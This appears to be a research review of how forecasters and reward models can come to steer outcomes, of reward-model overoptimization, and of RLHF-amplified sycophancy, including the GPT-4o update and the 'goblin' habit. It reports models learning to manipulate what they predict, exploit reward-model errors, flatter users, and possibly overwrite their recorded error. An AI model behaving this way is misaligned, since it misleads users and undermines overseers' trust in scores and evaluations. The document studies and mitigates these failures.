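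Hudson suggests using predictions to train AI systems that act in the world. Developers can generate several versions of a text and compare them, but such a system can take only one action at a time. Developers might therefore train it on the predicted outcomes of the actions it did not take. If the forecaster favoured predictable outcomes, the system would learn to propose predictable actions instead of good ones.

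Such training needs honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes. Hudson proves that a decision-maker with competing forecasters can get these forecasts by choosing at random among only the actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires taking a catastrophic action, but it doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about the actions it excludes.

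Language models pose a harder problem because they learn most of their predictive ability from existing text. Their predictions cannot affect that text, so there is no decision that developers could apply a zero-sum score to. Developers could add exercises in which a model's forecasts influence a decision. Having people make these decisions would probably cost too much at that scale, but simple AI systems could make them instead, and older models could write the scenarios. Even after this training, the model might still steer decisions in situations unlike the exercises.

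## Which training procedures teach a predictor to use its influence

The forecaster in Hudson's simulation learned to steer because its training deliberately accounted for how each forecast affected the decision. Most training procedures leave out these effects. They adjust a forecaster's predictions toward outcomes that have already occurred, without testing whether a different forecast would have led to an outcome that earned it a better score. But a small change in how engineers train or select models can reward steering without anyone intending it.

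### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three claims about a learner's incentive to behave in a certain way. The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

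The main example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts which ones users will click. Some users are easier to predict than others, so the system would score better if it drove the difficult ones away. That incentive stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with who visits the site later. Running several such systems and keeping the most accurate may reveal the incentive, because a system with an easier audience is more likely to be kept. The systems may still not pursue it, for example because it is too hard to learn which articles drive which users away.

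Developers already rely on hidden incentives. For example, a model would score higher on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so developers keep the answers out of its training.

Theorems about scoring rules show that an incentive to steer usually exists when forecasts affect outcomes, but not which training procedures reveal that incentive to the learner. Observing a trained forecaster does not settle this either, because one that never steers might start to with more data or a larger network. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

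### Why fitting observed outcomes leads to fixed points

At the first calm bank, where a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 40%, but 0% has the highest expected score. Suppose the newspaper has published 30% for many such banks, and 35% of them have had runs. An engineer with these records would conclude that 35% would have been a better forecast, and would raise the forecast to 35%. This lowers the expected score from 0.54 to 0.53, because the higher forecast also makes runs more common.

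As before, G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast of p. The rate at which the expected score changes as the forecast rises is

G″(p) (f(p) − p) + G′(p) f′(p).

The first term is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the actual probability, with that probability held fixed. The second is the gain from moving the probability itself. At a forecast of 30%, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.4. Training on the first term alone raises the forecast to 40%, while training on both lowers it to 0%.

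Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training uses only the first term. The model makes a forecast, an outcome occurs, and the algorithm calculates how the score for that outcome would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different. This calculation treats the outcome as a fixed number (programmers call this a stop-gradient), so the slope of f never appears. The first term is zero only at a fixed point, and the paper proves that small enough steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the reaction there is weak enough. Under the quadratic score, a slope of f between −1 and 1 is weak enough. Full retraining, which the newspaper used for its original bank forecasts, also compares forecasts against fixed outcomes, but moves to the best-scoring forecast in one step.

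Regret is the gap between a forecaster's score and the score it could have had in hindsight. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster's score with that of an expert who knew the probabilities of the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. A forecaster that always announces 0% at the calm bank scores 0.60, but the expert would have announced 20% and scored 0.68, so the regret is 0.08 per forecast. Announcing 40% scores only 0.52 but has no regret. Under this definition, if scores are bounded, average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when the average penalty for error does. Other researchers compare the forecaster's score with what a rival forecast would have scored on the outcomes that the rival forecast would have produced. By that definition, announcing 40% has a regret of 0.08 and announcing 0% has none. An algorithm that guarantees low regret may therefore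 report honestly or steer outcomes, depending on which definition its designers used.

Prediction markets also end up near fixed points if each trader has little weight. A small trader can profit by correcting the price, but can move it only slightly and so has almost no influence over the event.

Other procedures include the second term because they try out forecasts and observe the scores that follow. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, make a forecast more likely if a high score followed it. Q-learning estimates the average score that follows each possible forecast, then chooses the forecast with the highest estimate. Neither needs information about depositors. If the newspaper tried different forecasts on enough banks, it would find that 0% has the highest average score.

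| Procedure at the calm bank | What it compares | Where the forecast goes |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Forecasts, on outcomes already observed | 40% |
| Gradient steps on observed outcomes | Slightly different forecasts, on the same outcome | 40% |
| Market with many small traders | The price and each trader's own estimate | Close to 40% |
| Policy gradient | Scores that followed different published forecasts | 0% |
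| Q-learning with random trials | Average score after each published forecast | 0% |

### A test with two targets

In the supervised unit test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step and receives no other information. Both are random with an average of zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. The first number has a constant variance. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number is exactly zero at the next step.

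Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. An honest learner has an expected squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25 on it and none on the second. Its total error is more than a third lower than the honest learner's, even though its first prediction is worse.

Gradient descent does not find this solution. The false prediction immediately increases the error on the first number, and the gradient pulls it back toward zero. The false prediction reduces the error on the second number one step later, but that step's gradient does not account for the earlier prediction's effect. Learners trained with gradient descent almost always passed the test.

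Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and ranks them at regular intervals. The algorithm replaces the parameters and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, then varies all the learners' settings at random. In this test, the parameters are the predictions. A learner whose first prediction has drifted above 0.5 by chance has a second number that is easy to predict when the algorithm ranks the learners, so the algorithm is likely to copy it over a learner whose first prediction has not.

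The researchers varied the population from 10 to 1,000 learners and the number of steps between rankings. With large populations, learners often failed the test, although error was measured the same way as before. An engineer who checked only the error would have seen the tuning succeed. Larger populations failed more because they were more likely to contain an extreme learner for the algorithm to copy. Shorter intervals between rankings also made failure more common because they gave selection more chances to act.

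The two predictions in this test are separate parameters, whereas in a neural network the same weights help to produce many answers. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, considers whether such a network could learn to give a slightly worse answer to one question in order to make a later one easier. The gain on the later question strengthens whatever parts of the network answered it well, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. Those parts are not penalised for the worse earlier answer, so they should gradually displace the parts that produced it. Reinforcement learning can avoid this displacement by crediting earlier behaviour with later rewards.

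Demski presents this as a rough intuition and makes an exception for networks with a single coherent planning process that both manipulates the later question and exploits the result, since few other parts can share the gain. The argument also covers only effects on later questions. When a forecast changes the event it describes, the stop-gradient is a firmer reason to expect that training won't reward steering.

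### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues tested whether developers can prevent steering in reinforcement learning by counting only the immediate reward. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

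Defecting always gains an agent half a point in the current round and loses it a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the training to ignore future rewards, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperating would show that it had learned to use its influence over the next round.

Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method passed. Adding population-based training again produced many failures, even when the algorithm ranked agents after every step, using only a single reward. The likely reason is that an agent gains from defecting only once. In the next round, its earlier defection lowers its reward below that of the cooperators, so the algorithm soon overwrites it. Agents that have been cooperating for some time score higher because their past cooperation raises their current reward.

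Q-learning could fail in a similar way without any population. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) and the reward for defecting after defection (−0.5). Averaging these rewards can make cooperation look at least as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting move and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting; without them, it always learned to defect. The result shows that ignoring future rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent won't learn to use its influence, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in ordinary use.

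### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Each learner begins in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before the algorithm ranks the learners. A learner that makes the next step easier therefore improves the rank of the rival that arrives next instead of its own.

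Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of training without selection, and all 30 Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of ten agents ranked after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also requires copies of the environment that do not affect each other. A newspaper could rotate forecasters among towns with separate banks, but it could not do the same for forecasts of national inflation because there is only one national economy.

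It did not work in a third experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click and chose one to display at the top. Seeing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the site. In half the trials, they selected recommenders by accuracy after every ten steps.

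Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change both faster and more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Faster learning might explain some of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Those trained with selection had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

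Rotation had no significant effect on these changes, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because the copies of the site grew so different that a recommender suited to one worked poorly on the next. Because the simulation assumed that articles affect users, it cannot show how much real recommenders change their readers. It does show that selecting for accuracy can increase such changes even when each model's own training does not take them into account.

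### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict almost anything, and employees who argue over whether it will manipulate the world. One points out that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that its training only moves its answers toward what people have observed, unlike reinforcement learning, which would search for the answers that get the most reward.

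Ordinary gradient training does not teach even a powerful predictor to choose the self-fulfilling prediction with the best score. Suppose the original bank's correct forecasts were 10%, 60% and 95%. The 95% forecast would score best, but a newspaper that started at 55% and kept retraining would still end at 10%. The same is true of more complex models, because at any correct forecast the average gradient is zero for every weight in the network, including weights in any internal process that selects among correct forecasts.

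Training can still end at the most strongly self-fulfilling answer even when the procedure doesn't search for it. Suppose a machine predicts either A or B, choosing at random according to how often each has happened. If it predicts A, A happens 95% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. Each round of retraining then multiplies the share of A by 0.95, so a machine that starts by predicting A half the time predicts it only about 5% of the time after 45 rounds.

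In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would not, by default, deliberately make self-fulfilling prophecies. It might learn that a device called the Predict-O-Matic exists and makes accurate predictions, but would have no special reason to identify that device as itself. It also could not use its own prediction as evidence while still working out what to predict. Maxwell compared it to a brain scientist, who has a brain but has to learn how brains work by observation.

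In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. He argued that if the data contain enough information about the predictor for it to need a model of itself, a network that used the same parts to predict and to model itself would be simpler than one that stored its prediction method twice. Maxwell answered that most training data contain nothing about the model being trained.

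Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on whether the machine's predictions affected the data used to evaluate it. If they did, models that could find fixed points would predict more accurately, and enough training should favour them. Finnveden agreed that this probably would not happen if developers trained the machine only on data it could not affect and then froze it.

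Demski added a case in which neither the machine nor its training searches for a fixed point. A person often asks the machine what they will do next, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regular patterns, and its predictions work even better as suggestions. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may skip ahead to the prediction where the process would have ended, so that part of the search for a fixed point would happen inside the machine.

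The theory supports Maxwell's doubt that training rewards a machine for choosing the best-scoring prophecy. It gives less support to the idea that people are safe because the machine lacks self-knowledge. In the two-target test, the forecasts were only numbers and included no model of anything, but selection still produced learners that steered outcomes.

### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to steer outcomes even if nobody trains it on the effects of its predictions. The best demonstrated is selection outside the gradient, as in population-based training. Competition between companies could have the same effect, and so could a newspaper that keeps the forecaster with the better record. Suppose two forecasters each publish forecasts for a separate set of 100 calm banks, and one always announces the correct 40% while the other always announces 0%. The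 second would have the higher average score about five times in six. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a search for better training settings can also favor steering if engineers judge each setting by the total score its forecaster earns while its forecasts are affecting outcomes.

A model could also run a search of its own, either because developers built one in or because training produced one. It would estimate the score each of several forecasts would receive and announce the best. Whether such a model steers the outcome depends on how the search treats the outcome's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the search holds that probability constant while choosing a forecast, it can settle only on a fixed point, a forecast that matches the probability that results from announcing it. If the search accounts for the world's response to each forecast, it chooses the highest-scoring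 one.

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai suggested that a learned search might instead aim to make the recorded error small, and would then overwrite the stored number if it became able to. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because such an aim requires a detailed model of the computer, and training tends to produce simpler aims. Dai answered that the simpler aims would score worse if the training data were varied enough, so further training might replace them.

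Steering could also appear when a model trained only on historical data begins making forecasts that people read. Historical data does not reward steering, because the model's answers cannot change past outcomes, but it does not train the model to refrain from steering either. A model that has learned to describe outcomes and one that has learned to maximize its score give the same answers throughout training, so they receive the same scores. They may behave differently once their forecasts can affect outcomes.

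Finally, developers may create powerful models without using gradients. For example, they could generate many versions of a model at random, deploy each one and keep the one with the best score. This compares the full results of different forecasts, so at the calm bank it would favour versions that announce 0%.

### Language models

A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that test language models for these effects. The evidence comes from small simulations, and the way developers train language models is only a partial guide to what experiments on those models would find.

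A language model first learns from existing text, which its predictions cannot change, so any steering it does after that stage alone would have to come from how it generalizes. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which can reward a forecast for its consequences if it had any. If a company trains the model on questions whose answers are already known, the forecasts cannot affect those answers. If it instead publishes the model's forecasts, waits for the events and rewards the forecasts that scored well, its training includes the second term in the formula for the calm bank. The reward for steering may still be too small to learn from, since most single forecasts probably have little effect on events.

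Researchers could adapt the two-target test to language models at modest cost. They could give a model pairs of questions in which certain false answers to the first make the second much easier, then train one copy on the correct answers and another by reinforcement learning on its total score. They could also train a group of copies on the correct answers while repeatedly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. If language models behave like the simulated predictors, the first copy should answer honestly and the others should learn to give the false answers.

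## Reward models as the target of optimization

Reinforcement learning needs far more grades than people can supply, so developers use a reward model's scores instead. The reward model usually learns from comparisons people have already made. Its scores cannot affect those comparisons, so this training does not reward it for steering. Its influence begins when developers use its scores to choose answers or train a policy.

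### From comparisons to scores

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual procedure. A model that already follows instructions writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, R. The standard way to turn these numbers into a forecast is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

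1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model's forecast is a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. If A scores two points higher, the forecast is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the raters made. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the reward model does best when its forecasts match the raters' real rates of preference. The forecasts depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave them unchanged.

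Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and software returns the one with the highest score, while the policy itself stays the same. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the algorithm maximizes the average of

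R(y) − c log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the starting policy and the current policy assign to answer y, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the current policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

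### Why optimization finds the errors

The reward model is normally frozen while the policy is trained against it, so scoring answers doesn't change it, and it isn't rewarded for giving high scores. The policy will end up producing answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, whether or not a fixed scorer could count as an agent.

An answer's score is its real quality plus an error, so picking the highest score favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a gain in score that reflects better quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. When errors vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better in quality than the average answer. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law,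 the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, because picking higher scores still improves the answers on average.

Answers get worse when optimization pushes them outside the range that raters compared. Suppose raters saw answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and a policy trained on its scores may start writing 1,000 words where 200 would do. No rater compared answers that long, so nothing in the reward model's training corrected their scores.

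### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

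Let d be the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The gold score rose and then fell, following a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constant a describes how fast the answers improve at first, and b describes how soon further optimization starts to make them worse. For best-of-n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows a case with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

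| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers, and is gone at d = 4. Sixteen answers are enough for 90% of the largest possible gain. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

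Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimization. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy gained less from optimization. The divergence penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

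The constants and the meaning of d differ between the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, because many of its changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward. A safe divergence for one method therefore doesn't indicate what is safe for the other.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that true quality does not have to decline, even with best-of-n. The outcome depends on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed. If errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, true quality keeps rising with n. If large errors are somewhat more common, true quality levels off. If very large errors are common enough, the top scores carry almost no information about quality, and the chosen answer becomes no better than a random one. It can become worse than random if the reward model's errors vary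 most on bad answers.

Best-of-n also depends on a small part of the reward model's range, the highest scores. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% by score. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% has little effect until n approaches a thousand, and an average over ordinary answers would barely reflect it. But when Gui and colleagues examined real sets of answers in several domains, they rarely found that results declined as n grew, and only in code generation. The sets they took from a public benchmark had only 32 answers per prompt, so they could have missed flaws further up the range. Their measure of accuracy among the top scores also predicted where limiting n would help only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

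### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the most that a policy can allow itself, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

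The proof treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it puts two separate limits on how much a policy can improve quality. The first limit depends on how far the policy diverges from one that picks answers without regard to quality, and so gets average answers. If the divergence is at most K, the gain over that average is at most σ√(2K). This explains the early part of the 2022 curves, where quality rises in proportion to d.

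The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. A policy can at best find the best of those 2M answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). If only a share p of the answers suits a given prompt, the ceiling becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the lower of the two ceilings, including when the raters' choices are noisy.

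To test the law, they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they searched for the n that gave the highest gold score, choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They also tried giving high-scoring answers more weight, an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

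With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while curves based on √M and M accounted for 80.3% and 57.1%. Across all ten combinations of model size, noise and method, the √log M curve accounted for between 94.7% and 99.2%. A curve based on log M without the square root did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten trained models. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or train a policy.

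Under this law, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence budget by log 10, or about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n allows about ten times as many candidates. The gain rises much less. If 1% of answers suit any given prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling on the gain by about 12%. A stronger search cannot exceed that ceiling, because the comparisons lack the information it would need.

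How far developers can trust an evaluator as a target therefore depends on both its accuracy and how hard they optimize against it. The same reward model may be a good guide for choosing among 16 answers but a bad one for a long run of reinforcement learning. Developers cannot simply use the law to decide when to stop, because p is unknown in practice and much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not affect the reward. To find the peak, they need new ratings of the policy's answers from people or from an evaluator not used in training.

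### A bias that more ratings would not remove

The law for M allows the raters' choices to be noisy but not consistently biased. Real raters have biases, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces one of them from the comparisons to the policy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

If training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(R/c), where R is the answer's reward and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones. With c = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, and the policy agrees 40% of the time. With the same reward model but a weaker penalty, c = 1/3, training multiplies the odds by about 20,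 and the policy agrees 83% of the time. A one-point difference corresponds to raters preferring agreement in 73% of comparisons, so training can produce a policy that agrees more consistently than the raters would want.

The study used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, it generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

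Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires a detector for agreement, and training could then favor agreement that the detector misses. Similar problems arise when an AI judge replaces the human raters and the policy picks up the judge's biases in training.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

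A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

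The company called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the account describes no experiment that separates the effects of these changes. User ratings are still a likely source of the problem, because the person who gives a thumbs-up also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic in that situation, since a rater with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it.

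OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so this one shared much of the new training signal's bias and was poorly suited to reveal it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because users liked it. The company has since said it will block releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

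### The goblins

OpenAI's second case was mostly harmless, but the company traced its cause more closely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit became stronger in later models.

ChatGPT then offered several personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 80 times as often in its responses as in the rest. Investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal was meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, but it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

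OpenAI applied that reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Developers also reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Training on such examples makes a habit more common, so the next set of examples contains even more of it.

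OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it had the same habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. Correcting a reward signal does not change the answers it has already shaped or the models trained on those answers.

### Refitting the reward model

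Developers usually respond to overoptimization by collecting new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, fitting a new reward model to them, and training the policy again. The new reward model therefore learns from answers that an earlier one helped to produce. Performative prediction describes this kind of repeated retraining.

Retraining a reward model can overshoot in the same way as the traffic forecasts. Suppose people prefer answers of about 300 words, but the first comparisons cover only shorter ones. The first reward model favours length, and the policy trained on it moves to 1,000 words. When raters compare answers of around that length, they prefer the shorter ones. A simple reward model fitted only to these new comparisons would favour brevity, and the next policy might write 50 words. A reward model fitted to both sets of comparisons could place the peak near 300 words, provided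 it can represent a peak.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of refitting the reward model. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters instead of raters, and the policy was much smaller. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

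Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. If k rounds of reinforcement learning cover the same total distance d as a single round, and the constants stay the same, their law implies an extra gain of b d log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 b d, while going from three to four adds 0.29 b d.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted the policy from its original version in every round. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimized often failed to recover, even though the new reward model was better.

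Adding examples of known failures to a reward model's training comparisons may only replace those failures with new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) listed the behaviours that had earned a policy undeserved reward and retrained the reward model on examples of them. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons. During policy training, quality on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and the behaviours that earned undeserved reward were mostly different from the earlier ones.

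Refitting the reward model more often might stop a particular error before it grows. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward that measures how closely an answer resembles expert examples on eight features, including length. A reward fitted only to the starting policy's answers can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the policy's answers from the experts'. The paper therefore repeatedly refits the reward to distinguish the policy's latest answers from the experts', and tests whether this stops the policy from exploiting length. The expert examples stay the same throughout, so every refit compares the policy's answers with examples that the policy has not influenced.

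Some newer methods lack such a fixed reference. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model at every step of policy training. The reward model scores a group of the policy's answers, labels the clearer cases good or bad by those scores, and trains on these labels. This keeps its training data up to date with the policy's current answers and requires no new human ratings. But if the reward model overrates answers that mention goblins, it will tend to label them good, and training on those labels could strengthen the error.

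Some errors can persist even when humans rate answers in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives low scores to short answers. The policy stops writing them, so raters no longer see any, and the new comparisons contain nothing that would correct the error. The reward model is then performatively stable, because it is the best fit to the answers its own policy produces.

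Selecting between reward models could reward steering, even though fitting a reward model to raters' choices does not. Suppose developers train a separate policy with each of several reward models, then keep the reward model that best predicts raters' choices among its own policy's answers. A reward model whose policy writes a mix of excellent and terrible answers would have an advantage, since raters' choices between those are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues' simulated predictors learned to steer under this kind of selection, which developers can avoid by testing every reward model on the same set of answers.

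## Judges and monitors that decide what is trained, blocked or released

Developers mainly use the verdicts of judges and monitors to help set the reward in training, to filter training data, and to decide whether an action or release can go ahead. Each use hides different evidence about whether the verdict was right.

| Use of the verdict | What goes in | Who or what acts on it | What nobody observes afterwards |
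|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | An answer the policy has just written | A training algorithm, which makes highly scored answers more likely | How the policy would have turned out with a different judge |
| Filter | A possible training example | Software that deletes flagged examples before training | What the model would have learned from the deleted examples |
| Gate | A proposed action or a finished model | Software that blocks the action, or managers who decide on the release | What the blocked action or unreleased model would have done |

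### Training runs that differ only in the reward head

Researchers can get the missing evidence about a reward by training the same policy twice, with a different scorer each time. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with two versions of one reward model.

A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h. Its last layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers changed only these weights, w. For each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, they estimated the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. They then replaced w with

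w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

With λ = 1, the edited score has no linear relationship with the measured attribute in the data used to estimate C. For each attribute, the researchers chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than two percentage points. A combination of edits raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reward model from 20% to 56% on a test set where style conflicted with people's preferences.

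The researchers then trained each of two small policies twice, once with the original version of that reward model and once with the edited version. For each policy, both runs had the same starting point, prompts, divergence penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds of training, Claude Sonnet 5 graded the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward head | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy answers | Sycophantic answers | Average words |
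|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

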